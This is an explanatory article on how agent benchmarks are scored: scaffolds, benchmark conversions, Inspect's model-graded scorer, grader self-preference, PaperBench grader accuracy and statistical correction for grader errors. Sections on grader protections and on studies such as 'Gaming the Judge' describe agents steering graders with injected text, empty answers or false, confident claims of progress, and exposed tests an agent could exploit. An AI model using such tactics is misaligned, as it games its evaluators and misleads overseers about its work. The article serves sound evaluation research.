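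Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* records that Epoch AI replaced that setup in February 2026, upgrading the scaffold, the environments and the token limits together, and that scores rose significantly. Epoch AI reran the most important models and now hides the older results by default. As with METR's move, the new scores don't show how much each change contributed.

### Separating the model, the scaffold and the benchmark

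Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, tried to separate these effects with 21,730 attempts by nine models on nine benchmarks. They found that earlier work had tested four or more of these models in the same scaffold on only two of the nine benchmarks. For most of the others, readers couldn't tell whether a better score came from the model or its scaffold.

Kapoor and colleagues used two benchmarks to compare a general-purpose scaffold with one built for the task. The specialized scaffold did better in 11 of 12 comparisons on a small version of SWE-bench Verified and in 9 of 12 on CORE-Bench Hard, where agents reproduce the results of research papers. If the two were equally good, there would still be about a 15% chance of either scaffold doing better in nine or more of 12 comparisons, so the CORE-Bench Hard result is much less certain.

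The best scaffold also depended on the model. On a set of website tasks, Claude models did better with BrowserUse, which controls a browser through software, and OpenAI models did better with SeeAct, which works from screenshots. Testing every model in BrowserUse would therefore have favored Claude, even under identical conditions.

A specialized scaffold can also contain a fault that raises scores. Kapoor and colleagues found that a τ-bench scaffold from the benchmark's official repository included real test items among its example conversations. They discovered this only after paying for the runs, when they used a language model to search the transcripts. They then discarded the results.

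Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, made a larger comparison of eight models on 54 benchmarks, running each model in Terminus-2 and in its developer's own scaffold. After adjusting for benchmark difficulty, they found a range of 45 points between models and 9 points between scaffolds.

The model clearly mattered more in that comparison, but the models ranged widely in ability, from GPT-5 nano to Claude Opus 4.6. Between two leading models, 9 points could determine which ranks higher. On Harbor-Index, a set of 82 hard tasks by the same team, GPT-5.5 scored 28.0% in Codex and 19.5% in Terminus-2. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 20.7% in Claude Code, between GPT-5.5's two scores. Each score comes from one attempt per task, so even the 8.5-point gap between GPT-5.5's scores could be chance.

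Part of the gap comes from time limits and missing tools. Across all models on Harbor-Index, 42% of attempts in Terminus-2 timed out, compared with 26% in the other scaffolds. Terminus-2 gives the model only a command line, without built-in tools for images or the web.

### Testing a benchmark after moving it

Shi and colleagues also moved more than 80 benchmarks into Harbor. They warn that small differences in prompts, container images or scoring programs can shift a score by several points, so they tested each conversion with a "parity experiment". They ran the same agent and model with matching settings on the original benchmark and on the Harbor version, normally three times each. A conversion passed if the two averages differed by no more than their standard errors allowed. If it failed, the team looked for the fault and repeated the test.

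Unlike METR's comparison, this procedure holds the scaffold constant. Its main weakness is that it can miss fairly large differences when the sample is small. For SWE-bench Pro, the team tested 100 of the 731 tasks. If results there vary as much as in Bjarnason and colleagues' experiments, the standard error of the difference is about 2.7 points, so a conversion that changed the true score by 5 points would pass roughly half the time. Rerunning failed tests also gives a faulty conversion more chances to pass.

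Some conversions have an extra source of error because the team compared them with an earlier Terminal-Bench version, which evaluators had compared with the original. If each comparison has a standard error of 2 points, the combined standard error is 2.8 points.

Matching averages can also hide faults in individual tasks. Reviewers examined four tasks from the GAIA2 benchmark and found that Harbor's version never triggered the events the scorer was waiting for. Every attempt at those tasks timed out, whatever the agent did.

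A conversion that passes with one agent may also give misleading scores for another. In the original SWE-Lancer, agents could replace the tests but not read them. Harbor's version leaves the tests unzipped in the agent's environment, so an agent could read them too. This doesn't affect the score of an agent that ignores the tests, but Shi and colleagues' parity result wouldn't apply to an agent that exploits them.

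An evaluator can also check a new setup by trying to reproduce someone else's published score. Before testing other models on SWE-bench Pro, CAIS ran GPT-5.4 in Codex through Harbor and reproduced OpenAI's reported result. During its first large runs, CAIS found several faults in Harbor and contributed fixes.

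## Inspect's model-graded scorer and how it reaches a grade

Most of the benchmarks in the previous sections run tests on an agent's code or check the final state of its environment. For open-ended answers such as a written analysis, Inspect's main scorer is model_graded_qa(), which uses a model to grade the answer. Several of the scorer's settings can change the score even when the agent's work stays the same.

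### From an answer to a grade

Suppose an agent has a spreadsheet of a company's sales in its sandbox, and the task asks which region's revenue fell most in 2025 and why. The scorer fills in a template with four main parts and sends the result to the grader:

| Part | Where it comes from | In this example |
|---|---|---|
| Question | The task's original input | "Which region's revenue fell most in 2025, and why?" |
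| Submission | The agent's final message | "The North, by 12%, because its largest customer left in March." |
| Criterion | The "target" field in the dataset | "The answer should name the North and the loss of its largest customer." |
| Instructions | Inspect's defaults or the evaluator's own | Explain the reasoning, then end with a grade |

The grader writes that the answer names the right region and the right cause, and ends with "GRADE: C" for correct. The scorer searches the response for grades in this format, takes the last one it finds and records a 1. It would record "GRADE: I", for incorrect, as a 0. Inspect saves the whole response, so the evaluator can read the grader's reasons later.

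The criterion doesn't mention the 12%, so an agent that wrote 21% would probably pass too. The criterion can also be missing. UK AISI's *Model Grading* explains that this part of the prompt is blank if the dataset has no target, and the grader then has to decide what counts as correct. An evaluation that applies the same rule to every item, such as whether a model agrees with a user's false belief, can include that rule in the template instead.

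A second scorer, model_graded_fact(), works the same way, but its template has the grader check whether the answer contains a particular fact. This is useful when a longer text contains a short factual answer. If the reference were "the North", the agent's answer could pass even if it gave the wrong reason for the fall.

Anyone who writes a custom scorer has to make sure that Inspect converts the scorer's grades to the right numbers. According to UK AISI's *Custom Scorers*, Inspect by default converts any word it doesn't recognize, such as "pass", to 0, so an agent graded "pass" on every task would score zero.

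### Which model does the grading

The evaluator can name a grader in the scorer's settings or assign a model to the "grader" role when the evaluation starts. If the evaluator does neither, the model under test grades its own answers.

When an evaluator compares several models this way, each score comes from a different grader. Suppose two models each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly and, when grading themselves, pass all 60. If one also passes 5 of its 40 wrong answers and the other passes 15, they score 65% and 75% despite having the same number of correct answers. Authors can prevent this by marking the grader role as required, so that Inspect raises an error if no model is assigned to it.

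### What the grader receives

By default, the grader receives the original question and the agent's final message, but not the history of the run. The grader therefore has no record of whether the agent analyzed the spreadsheet, guessed or found the answer online. On a coding task, an agent that copied a published fix could look the same as one that worked out its own.

The default also causes problems when the agent's work is in a file. If the agent saved its analysis as a report and ended with "The report is finished", the grader would receive only that sentence and would probably fail even a good report.

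Setting include_history to true adds the full conversation to the prompt. Evaluators can also supply a function that selects or rearranges what the grader receives. The history gives the grader more evidence, but also much more text that the agent wrote.

### Near misses and unstable grades

With partial credit turned on, the grader can also give a nearly right answer a P, which counts as 0.5. Suppose that of 100 answers, 60 are right, 20 are nearly right and 20 are wrong. The score should be 70% with partial credit, but without it the score could be anywhere from 60% to 80%, depending on how the grader treats the nearly right answers.

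The grader may also grade the same borderline answer differently each time. Inspect runs graders at the provider's default settings, which often means a temperature above zero and no fixed seed (a number that makes random choices repeatable). If 10 of 100 answers are borderline and the grader passes each of them half the time, the score has a standard deviation of 1.6 points from grading alone.

UK AISI suggests setting the grader's temperature to zero and fixing the seed where the provider allows it. But OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna reasons by default, and Inspect ignores the temperature setting while an OpenAI model is reasoning. To use temperature zero, the evaluator would have to turn reasoning off, which could make the grader less accurate on difficult answers. Even then, some grades may change between runs.

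UK AISI also recommends running the evaluation several times to see how much the grades vary. The agent's answers will vary between runs too, so an evaluator can grade the same answers repeatedly to measure how much of the variation comes from the grader. The "inspect score" command, described in UK AISI's *Scoring Workflow*, grades the answers in a saved log without running the agent again.

### Panels and unreadable grades

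An evaluator can use several graders, each of which grades the answer independently. Inspect assigns a grade only if more than half of the graders give it. If Inspect can't read one grader's verdict, that vote is lost but the threshold stays the same, so with three graders, two always have to agree.

Inspect previously used the most common grade and broke ties by the order in which the evaluator had listed the graders. Evaluators can still choose this older rule, called "mode". The table compares the two rules for a panel of three:

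| Grades, in the order of the list | Majority rule | Older "mode" rule |
|---|---|---|
| C, C, unreadable | C | C |
| C, I, unreadable | No score | C |
| I, C, unreadable | No score | I |
| C, P, I | No score | C |

The majority rule avoids deciding a grade by list order, but it leaves more answers without a score, probably including many borderline ones. Inspect records every grader's vote, so an evaluator can check which answers the graders disagreed on.

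If three graders were each right 90% of the time and made independent mistakes, the majority would be right about 97% of the time. Real graders tend to be misled by some of the same answers, so the benefit is probably smaller.

When Inspect uses a single grader and can't read its grade, it leaves the answer out of the score without asking the grader again. Inspect also treats a "P" as unreadable if the evaluator is using the default instructions and hasn't turned on partial credit.

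Missing grades are harder to notice when the agent attempts each task more than once. If one of two attempts passes and the other's grade is unreadable, Inspect by default leaves the unreadable grade out of the average. As UK AISI notes, the task then counts as a full success and the summary shows no unscored tasks. The missing grade appears only in the results for the individual attempts.

If a request to the grader fails and the evaluator has turned on retries for errors, Inspect may rerun the whole task, which gives the agent a new attempt.

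### Protections against text that steers the grader

The grader reads the agent's text, some of which could be an attempt to influence the grade. The agent might write such text deliberately or copy it from a website. Inspect's built-in graders have several protections against this.

Inspect takes the last grade in the grader's response. While reasoning, a grader may quote a part of the submission that contains a grade, but the quoted grade doesn't count because the instructions tell the grader to end with its own verdict. With the default instructions and search pattern, if the last grade isn't one of the permitted options, Inspect leaves the answer unscored instead of using an earlier grade. An evaluator who writes a new pattern may lose this protection.

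Inspect also puts each part of the prompt between markers that contain a random eight-character code. It generates the code after the agent has written its submission, so the agent would have to guess it from about 4.3 billion possibilities. The template includes directions for the grader to treat any marker without the code as part of the surrounding text, and to treat the question and submission as material to grade, not instructions. This works only if the grader follows those directions.

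Older templates and many custom ones use fixed markers, which an agent could copy. Before building the prompt, Inspect alters any copies it finds in the question, submission, criterion or other task data. UK AISI calls this a partial defense because a grader might still mistake an altered marker for a real one, and because Inspect doesn't alter markers made from look-alike characters. UK AISI recommends adding the random code to custom templates too.

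Each grading request contains a new random code, so the prompt is different each time and regrading a saved log may not reproduce the original grades exactly. Suppose an evaluator corrects a criterion, regrades 500 answers and finds that 20 grades have changed. Some of those might have changed even without the correction, and regrading once with the old criterion would show roughly how many.

### Empty answers and confident reasoning

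These protections make a submission less likely to be mistaken for part of the grading prompt, but it can still mislead the grader in other ways. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) describes a model that started producing very short answers with no real content during training because its grader kept rewarding them. Similar answers misled many other strong graders, even when they had a reference answer.

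The survey *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that graders, including GPT-4o and Claude 4, passed such empty answers up to 80% to 90% of the time. These are the highest rates, not averages, and newer graders may do better. An evaluator can easily test for this weakness by giving the grader a few empty answers before the evaluation.

Agents also write out their reasoning as they work, and graders often receive it. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) tested how much this text affects the grade, using 800 recorded runs of web agents and nine graders. The researchers rewrote the agents' reasoning but kept every action and screenshot the same, so any change in the grade came from the reasoning.

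Rewriting the agent's reasoning to include false claims of progress raised the false-pass rate by 20 to 30 points for two of the graders, GPT-4o and GLM-4.1V. Making the reasoning sound more confident without adding claims typically raised the rate by 5 to 10 points. Graders with similar accuracy on the original runs differed in how easily the rewritten runs misled them.

Warning the graders not to trust the agent's reasoning helped only partly. The increase from false claims of progress fell from 27 points to 18 for GPT-4o, and from 7.5 points to 3 for o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4. Graders that were harder to mislead often also rejected more runs that had succeeded.

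The researchers also gave the same 50 web tasks to two agents based on GPT-5 mini, one told to report problems plainly and the other to sound confident and play problems down. The two agents succeeded about equally often, but GPT-4o and GLM-4.1V overestimated the confident agent's success rate by about 20 points or more. A scaffold whose prompt encourages a confident tone could therefore raise a graded score without improving the work.

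In both experiments, the researchers created the misleading reasoning on purpose, so the results show how vulnerable the graders were but not how often ordinary agents mislead them.

### Do graders favor their own answers?

A model that gives its own answers higher grades than other models' answers may be biased, or its answers may be better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore compares a grader's scores with independent judgments of the same answers.

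Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, studied graders that give a pass or fail on each criterion, much as model_graded_qa() does. They had 12 models grade one another's answers and their own. On two of their three benchmarks, a program could check every criterion, so they knew which answers had really failed. For each grader they calculated

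false-pass rate on its own answers / average false-pass rate on unrelated models' answers

A ratio of 1 means no self-preference, even if the grader is lenient, because it is equally lenient with everyone. The table shows five of the graders:

| Grader | Following instructions (IFEval) | Programming (LiveCodeBench) | Medical conversations (HealthBench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.47 | 20.15 | 1.54 |
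| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 1.78 | 0.93 |
| Qwen3 235B | 1.30 | 0.83 | 1.12 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.12 | 1.34 | 0.71 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.08 | 1.03 | 1.10 |

The ratios vary so much between models and benchmarks that no single correction would work for all of them. Some are also uncertain. GPT-5's ratio of 1.47 has a 95% interval from 0.48 to 2.53, so its difference from 1 could be due to chance.

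GPT-5's ratio of 20 on programming can come from relatively few mistakes, because GPT-5 was the most accurate grader on that benchmark, with 97% of its verdicts correct. It is also a strong programmer, so the faults in its failed programs may be harder to find. When Pombal and colleagues compared only answers that were about equally hard to grade, the ratio was between 7 and 15 in three of four groups and zero in the easiest. Difficulty therefore explains part of the effect, but probably not all of it.

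On HealthBench, where many criteria are subjective, Pombal and colleagues compared each grader with the majority vote of a panel. After adjusting for general leniency, they found that GPT-5 raised its own score by 4.6 points and Gemma 3 4B raised its own by 10.9. For the other ten graders, the effect was between −2.1 and +2.6 points. Graders' bias toward their own answers was larger on criteria about communication or emergency referrals, and on criteria that described a fault the answer should avoid.

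Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, argue that much of graders' apparent bias toward their own answers in earlier research reflected uncertainty. A grader that got a question wrong may be unable to identify the better of two answers, and so may choose its own wrong answer by chance. To test this, they replaced the grader's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and measured how often the grader preferred the replacement.

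This control accounted for 89.6% of the apparent self-preference, and about half of the earlier results were no longer statistically significant. On a set of mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-72B's average preference for its own wrong answers was 54.1%, only 20 points higher than for other models' wrong answers. Llama 3.2 3B preferred other models' wrong answers to its own by 5 points.

The two studies conflict less than they might seem to. Roytburg and colleagues tested older models that chose between two answers, whereas Inspect's grader judges one answer at a time. Pombal and colleagues found more self-preference in pairwise comparisons than in pass-or-fail grading, and their ratio already compares how a grader treats its own failures with how it treats other models' failures. Both studies found that a real bias remains in some models. *UDA* (2025) found that some graders score their own answers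 lower than other graders do.

Since evaluators can't easily predict which models are biased, the safest choice is a grader from a different developer than any of the models under test. A different model from the same family may not be enough, because Gemma graders also tended to overrate other Gemma models. If the evaluation covers every major developer, a panel of graders can help. In Pombal and colleagues' tests, a panel of five reduced but didn't eliminate self-preference, and including accurate graders mattered more than including many model families.

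### What to give the grader in an agent task

A grader can judge an agent's work only from the evidence it receives, and the agent controls much of that evidence:

| Evidence | What it can show | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer | What the agent says it did or found | The agent |
| Files in the sandbox | What the agent produced | The agent, until it stops |
| Transcript of a native agent | The agent's commands and their output | Inspect records it, but the agent can alter the programs that produce the output |
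| Transcript of a bridged agent | The model's responses and the tool results | Inspect records the responses, but the agent reports the tool results |
| Output of hidden tests | Whether the work passes the tests | The evaluator, if the tests run where the agent can't change them |

To grade a factual question with a precise criterion, the grader often needs only the agent's final answer. If the task is to produce something, such as a report, the grader needs the report itself. model_graded_qa() doesn't open files in the sandbox, but according to UK AISI's *Scoring*, evaluators can write custom scorers that inspect the sandbox and call models. Such a scorer could read the report and include it in the grader's prompt.

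A custom scorer can also leave less for the grader to decide. In the sales example, it could calculate each region's fall in revenue from a copy of the spreadsheet stored outside the sandbox, where the agent couldn't have changed the figures. The grader would then judge only the explanation.

The transcript is most useful for checking how the agent worked, for example whether it used a forbidden source. The grader may judge the agent's success more accurately without seeing its reasoning, given the results of *Gaming the Judge*. An evaluator can use the history function to remove the reasoning and keep the commands and their output.

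Inspect can also combine a grader with a simpler check. Its cascade() function runs the cheapest scorer first and calls the grader only if that scorer doesn't pass the answer. This saves money, and the grader can accept correct answers that the first scorer missed because of an unexpected format. But the grader never reviews an answer that the first scorer passed, so UK AISI's *inspect_ai.scorer* warns that cascade() relies on the earlier scorers not producing false passes.

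## PaperBench and the accuracy of graders on agents' work

Evaluators have to compare a grader's verdicts with those of experts to find out how often the grader is right. OpenAI did this for PaperBench, a benchmark in which agents try to replicate published AI research and a model grades the result.

### From a paper to a score

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) tests whether agents can reproduce the experiments in 20 papers from a 2024 machine-learning conference. In each run, the agent receives the text of one paper and has to write the code from scratch. It works for up to 12 hours in a Docker container with a graphics processor and internet access, but may not use the original authors' code. The team searched the agents' logs for forbidden web addresses and gave 10 of 646 runs a score of zero for breaking this rule.

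When the agent stops, the harness copies its code to a new virtual machine and runs reproduce.sh, a script the agent had to write. This tests whether the code works outside the container where the agent built it and separates results the code produces from numbers the agent saved earlier.

The grader then applies a rubric, a tree of requirements that the team wrote with one of the paper's authors over several weeks. The 20 rubrics contain 8,316 "leaves", the requirements at the ends of the branches, and the grader passes or fails each leaf separately. Each branch's score is the weighted average of the scores below it, and the root's score is the final score.

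Suppose a rubric has two branches. The first has a weight of 3 and contains two leaves, one for the code (weight 2) and one for running it (weight 1). The second has a weight of 1 and contains one leaf, for the result. The agent has written the method correctly, but reproduce.sh crashes before training starts:

| Leaf | Type | What the grader reads | Grade | Share of the final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
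| The code implements the method | Code Development | Documentation, source code, reproduce.sh | Pass | 3/4 × 2/3 = 50% |
| The training ran | Execution | The same files and the log of the rerun | Fail | 3/4 × 1/3 = 25% |
| The result matches the paper | Result Match | Documentation, reproduce.sh, the log and new output files | Fail | 25% |

The first branch scores 2/3 and the second scores 0, so the final score is (3 × 2/3 + 1 × 0)/4 = 50%. If the grader wrongly failed the code, the final score would be 0. A real rubric has 69 to 1,963 leaves, so one mistake usually matters much less, but mistakes that mostly go in one direction don't cancel out.

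The best agent in the main experiment, based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 21.0%, and one based on OpenAI's o1 scored 13.2%. With a different scaffold that prevented agents from stopping early, o1's score rose to 24.4% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell to 16.1%.

### Checking the grader against experts

To test the grader, Starace and colleagues had experts grade partial replications of five papers, leaf by leaf, and treated the experts' verdicts as correct. They measured the grader's agreement with them using the F1 score, which is 1 for a perfect grader and combines precision (the share of the grader's passes that are right) and recall (the share of satisfied requirements that the grader passes).

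| Grader | F1 | Cost per paper |
|---|---|---|
| Random guesses | 0.49 | – |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.59 | $8 |
| GPT-4o | 0.73 | $120 |
| o3-mini | 0.83 | $66 |
| o1 | 0.84 | $830 |
| Human expert | Treated as correct | About $1,200 |

Grading three attempts at each of the 20 papers would cost about $4,000 with o3-mini, $50,000 with o1 and $72,000 with human experts, assuming an expert spends 12 hours on each attempt at $100 an hour. The team chose o3-mini as the grader.

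The grader's accuracy depended on the type of leaf. The F1 score was 0.94 for Result Match, 0.82 for Execution and 0.72 for Code Development. Comparing a number in an output file with one in a paper is easier than judging whether code is correct by reading it. But only 7% of the leaves are Result Match, while 44% are Code Development.

The weakness matters most for PaperBench Code-Dev, a cheaper version that skips the rerun and grades only Code Development leaves. Grading costs about $10 per paper instead of $66, but o3-mini is less accurate on these leaves than on any other type. For o1, the correlation between scores on the two versions was only 0.48. *What Makes AI Research Replicable?* (2025) uses a small set of Code-Dev papers with the same grader, so its results have the same uncertainty.

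The grader's F1 of 0.83 may not apply to agents' real submissions, because it was measured on five replications that were either written from scratch or adapted from the original authors' code. If the grader wrongly passed 17% of the leaves that should fail, a submission that met no requirements would score about 17%. But o3-mini scored only 2.6% when it was the agent, so the grader must have wrongly passed far fewer leaves in its work. One reason is that a submission without reproduce.sh automatically fails every Execution and Result Match leaf. Starace and colleagues did not test the grader on submissions designed to deceive it, and left that to future work.

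A newer model isn't necessarily a better grader of replications. *ReplicatorBench* (2026), which covers the social and behavioral sciences, compared two models' scores with human scores on 128 checkpoints. The correlation was 0.66 for GPT-4o and 0.53 for GPT-5. The gap isn't conclusive with so few checkpoints, but it led the team to keep GPT-4o as its main grader.

### Web agents, graders and fixed rules

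PaperBench's grader reads code and results. Graders of web agents usually have to judge a sequence of actions, and in 2025 they were less accurate than PaperBench's grader. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) collected 1,302 transcripts from four models on five web benchmarks. Six experts labeled each run as a success or a failure, and the paper compared their labels with the verdicts of 12 graders and of the benchmarks' own rules, such as exact matching.

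None of the graders reached 70% precision, so at least 30% of the runs that each one passed were failures. The rules had a precision of 83.8% but recognized only 55.9% of the successful runs. In one task, a rule required the answer "Acadia National Park" and rejected a full sentence that named the park.

A scorer's recall divided by its precision is the ratio of its overall success rate to the experts'. For the most precise grader, based on GPT-4o, the ratio is 83.1/69.8 = 1.19, so it reported about 19% more successes than the experts did. For the rules, the ratio is 55.9/83.8 = 0.67, so they reported a third fewer.

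These errors also changed the order of two agents on WebArena:

| Agent | Experts | GPT-4o as grader | Benchmark's rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.1% | 64.1% | 30.8% |
| GPT-4o | 42.3% | 50.0% | 25.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 33.3% | 52.6% | 29.5% |
| Llama 3.3 | 22.4% | 27.6% | 18.4% |

The experts scored GPT-4o 9 percentage points above Qwen2.5-VL, but both automatic methods scored GPT-4o lower. The percentages are consistent with 78 runs per agent, so GPT-4o, as the grader, credited Qwen2.5-VL with 15 more successes than the experts did and itself with 6 more. Self-preference therefore can't explain the reversed ranking.

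Some of the grading mistakes came from trusting the agent's account. One task asked for the product in the second row and second column of a page. Qwen2.5-VL opened the second product in the first row and wrote that it was the right one, and the grader accepted this. Another task was to buy cereal. The agent only added it to the cart, but the grader concluded that the agent had bought it. More evidence didn't always help. A grader based on GPT-4o mini had a precision of 64.5% when given a screenshot of the final page, and 62.1% when also given a text description of the page's structure.

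The experts weren't perfect either. When a second expert labeled GPT-4o's WebArena runs, the two agreed on 89.3% of them.

### Graders in 2026

Newer graders can come much closer to human judgment. In *SkillForgeBench* (2026), GPT-5.5, running in Codex at extra-high reasoning effort, graded Claude Opus 4.8's work on 50 tasks. It agreed with human judgments on about 96% of 941 decisions, while random verdicts with the same pass rates would have agreed on about 64%. Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for this chance agreement, was at least 0.90.

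Two runs of the grader differed from each other about as often as each differed from the human judgments. On one measure of task completion, the human judgments gave a score of 28%, and the two grader runs gave 28% and 30%. This is the strongest recent evidence that a model can grade agents' work accurately, but the benchmark's developers were testing their own grader. Because they tested it on only one agent, the results can't show whether it is equally accurate on other models' work.

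*HealthAdminBench* (2026) found that GPT-5.4 agreed with human reviewers 93.3% of the time on healthcare administration tasks, as often as the reviewers agreed with one another. The comparison used only 60 subtasks, so the 95% interval is wide, from 87.4% to 97.1%. In *Agent-ValueBench* (2026), where items score 0, 1 or 2, a grader matched psychologists on 91.8% of 1,080 items. When they disagreed, the grader most often gave a 2 where the psychologists gave a 1, so it sometimes gave full credit for partial success.

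Other tasks remain much harder to grade. In *LitReview Arena* (2026), experts and a Qwen grader compared literature reviews written by people and by models. The experts ranked the human drafts first, but the grader rated GPT-5.2 far higher on overall usefulness, with an Elo rating (calculated from pairwise comparisons) of 2,490 against 310 for people. The grader did moderately well at checking whether a review covered the expected papers, but struggled to tell sound analysis from plausible errors.

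*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) cites a result by Mohammadi in which graders found only 45% of the defects in runs with a correct final answer. A grader might therefore be accurate enough to judge whether an agent succeeded but not whether it broke a rule along the way.

### Correcting a score for the grader's errors

If an evaluator knows how often a grader makes each kind of mistake, the overall score can be corrected. Sensitivity is the share of successful runs that the grader passes, and specificity is the share of failed runs that it fails. The observed pass rate contains both correct and false passes:

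observed = true × sensitivity + (1 − true) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives

true = (observed + specificity − 1)/(sensitivity + specificity − 1)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends correcting the grader's pass rate with a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests. Suppose a grader with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.80 passes 50% of an agent's runs. The true success rate is (0.50 + 0.80 − 1)/(0.90 + 0.80 − 1) = 0.30/0.70, or about 43%. In 700 runs, that is 300 successes and 400 failures. The grader passes 270 of the successes (90%) and 80 of the failures (20%), for a total of 350 passes, or 50% of the runs.

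The same grader can also make a score too low. If the true success rate were 90%, the grader would report 0.90 × 0.90 + 0.10 × 0.20 = 83%. The two kinds of error cancel out only at a true rate of about 67%. The reported rate is too high below that point and too low above it.

Precision can't replace specificity in the formula because it depends on how often the agent succeeds. With the same error rates, this grader's precision would be 82% for an agent that succeeds half the time but 33% for one that succeeds 10% of the time.

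### How unequal errors reverse a ranking

If the grader has the same error rates for two agents, it normally shrinks the gap between them but keeps their order. With a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.80, a true lead of 5 points becomes 3.5 points. The order can change if the grader finds one agent's failures harder to recognize, perhaps because that agent describes its work more confidently:

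| Agent | True success rate | Sensitivity | Specificity | Observed success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.40 × 0.90 + 0.60 × 0.20 = 48% |
| B | 45% | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.45 × 0.90 + 0.55 × 0.05 = 43.25% |

B is 5 points better but appears almost 5 points worse. Running more tasks would only make the wrong result look more certain.

Applying the same correction to both agents widens A's false lead from 4.75 points to 6.1. If the evaluator uses the average specificity, 0.875, the corrected rates are 45.8% for A and 39.7% for B. The evaluator therefore has to measure the grader's errors separately for each agent.

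*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports such a reversal in real data. On a set of biology exam questions, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the grader, Mistral Large, scored Gemma 12.7 points lower than Qwen. Applying the same correction to both models widened that gap to 33 points. Correcting each model separately gave a difference close to zero, with an interval from −64 to +53 points.

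The interval is wide because the grader was barely better than chance on Gemma's answers. The formula divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1, which was only 0.09 for Gemma, so small errors in the estimates were greatly magnified. Fiedler recommends reporting this quantity for each model and making a weaker claim when it is low or differs between models. The case shows that a reversal can happen, but it doesn't show how often that happens with agents, because the data were exam answers from small models.

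### The human-labeled sample

Estimating a grader's sensitivity and specificity requires a sample of runs that both people and the grader have judged. In *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), for example, three experts labeled 100 randomly chosen transcripts, 20 from each of five agent setups, without seeing the grader's verdicts. They received the same information as the grader, so a disagreement couldn't come from one side having more evidence. But the experts and the grader can both miss a fault if that information contains no evidence of it.

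Twenty runs per setup are too few to compare the grader's error rates between agents. If 10 of them are failures and the true specificity is 0.80, the estimate has a standard error of about 0.13, so 20 runs can't reliably distinguish 0.80 from 0.95.

The correction also makes the final score less certain. If n is the number of graded runs, and people have labeled f failures and s successes, the standard error is approximately

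sqrt(p(1 − p)/n + (1 − t)² × c(1 − c)/f + t² × e(1 − e)/s)/(e + c − 1)

where p is the observed rate, t the corrected rate, e the sensitivity and c the specificity. The table applies this to the example with a corrected score of 43%, assuming that half of the labeled runs are successes:

| Graded runs | Human-labeled runs | Standard error of the corrected score |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | None, because the error rates are known exactly | 5.1 points |
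| 200 | 200 | 6.3 points |
| 200 | 100 | 7.3 points |
| Unlimited | 200 | 3.7 points |

Without the correction, the standard error for 200 runs would be 3.5 points, but the error bar would be centered on the wrong score. With 200 graded and 200 labeled runs for each agent, the standard error of the corrected difference between A and B would be about 8 points. The evaluator would learn that the ranking is uncertain, but could not conclude that B is better.

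In an example from Lee and colleagues, about 200 labels produce an interval narrower than 10 points. The example is unusually favorable because the corrected score is zero, so the interval can only extend upwards.

Sometimes it is better to use human labels alone, without the grader. If people labeled a random sample of 200 of the agent's runs, the success rate in that sample would have a standard error of 3.5 points, slightly smaller than the correction's standard error even with unlimited graded runs. With a more accurate grader, whose sensitivity and specificity are both 0.96, the correction would reduce the standard error to about 1.5 points. The correction is also more useful if the same labels can be used for several agents, but this works only if the grader's error rates are the same for all of them.

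Fiedler had the best results with PPI++, a method that starts from the pass rate in the human labels and uses the grader only to adjust it. Suppose people pass 43% of a random sample, while the grader passes 52% of the sample and 50% of all runs. The sample was probably a little easier than the full set, so PPI++ lowers the 43% by part of that 2-point difference. The adjustment is smaller when the grader is worse, so a poor grader does little harm. In the biology case, PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead but estimated its lead at about 15 points, which was too high.

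How evaluators choose a sample determines what they can calculate from it. *HealthAdminBench* sampled 30 subtasks that the grader had passed and 30 that it had failed. This shows how often each verdict is right, but doesn't directly give the grader's sensitivity or specificity. An evaluator can still use such a sample to estimate an agent's true pass rate. If people confirmed 90% of the agent's passes and 95% of its fails, and the grader had passed half of all its runs, the true pass rate would be 0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 47.5%.

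All of these methods treat the human labels as correct. When experts disagree on a tenth of the runs, as they do on WebArena, some of the grader's apparent errors may be mistakes in the human labels.

### Tests make mistakes too

For code, evaluators can often avoid graders by running tests, but tests can produce as many false passes as a weak grader. *InfraDev* (Deng, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) gave six models 36 tasks based on real changes to software that trains and runs large AI models. Of the 216 submissions, 102 passed all the tests that the software's developers had written for the change. Only 69 of these also passed additional hidden tests, which the researchers call probes, and the other 33 (32%) failed.

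The official tests often didn't check whether a change achieved its purpose. In 13 of the 15 performance tasks, no official test measured whether the new code saved time, memory or communication. One task was to send only the values that had changed since the last update. Its probe rejects a version that sends 65,536 values when only 655 have changed.

To write the probes, an AI agent first built wrong solutions that passed the official tests. Each probe had to reject those solutions and accept the developers' own. A correct solution with a different design might still fail a probe, so some of the 33 rejections could be mistakes.

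Stricter tests can also fail correct programs if the instructions don't mention everything the tests require. When Deng and colleagues replaced their own instructions with the developers' original descriptions, the two models they tested solved none of the 19 tasks from one project. The original descriptions left out details such as the names of functions that the tests call.

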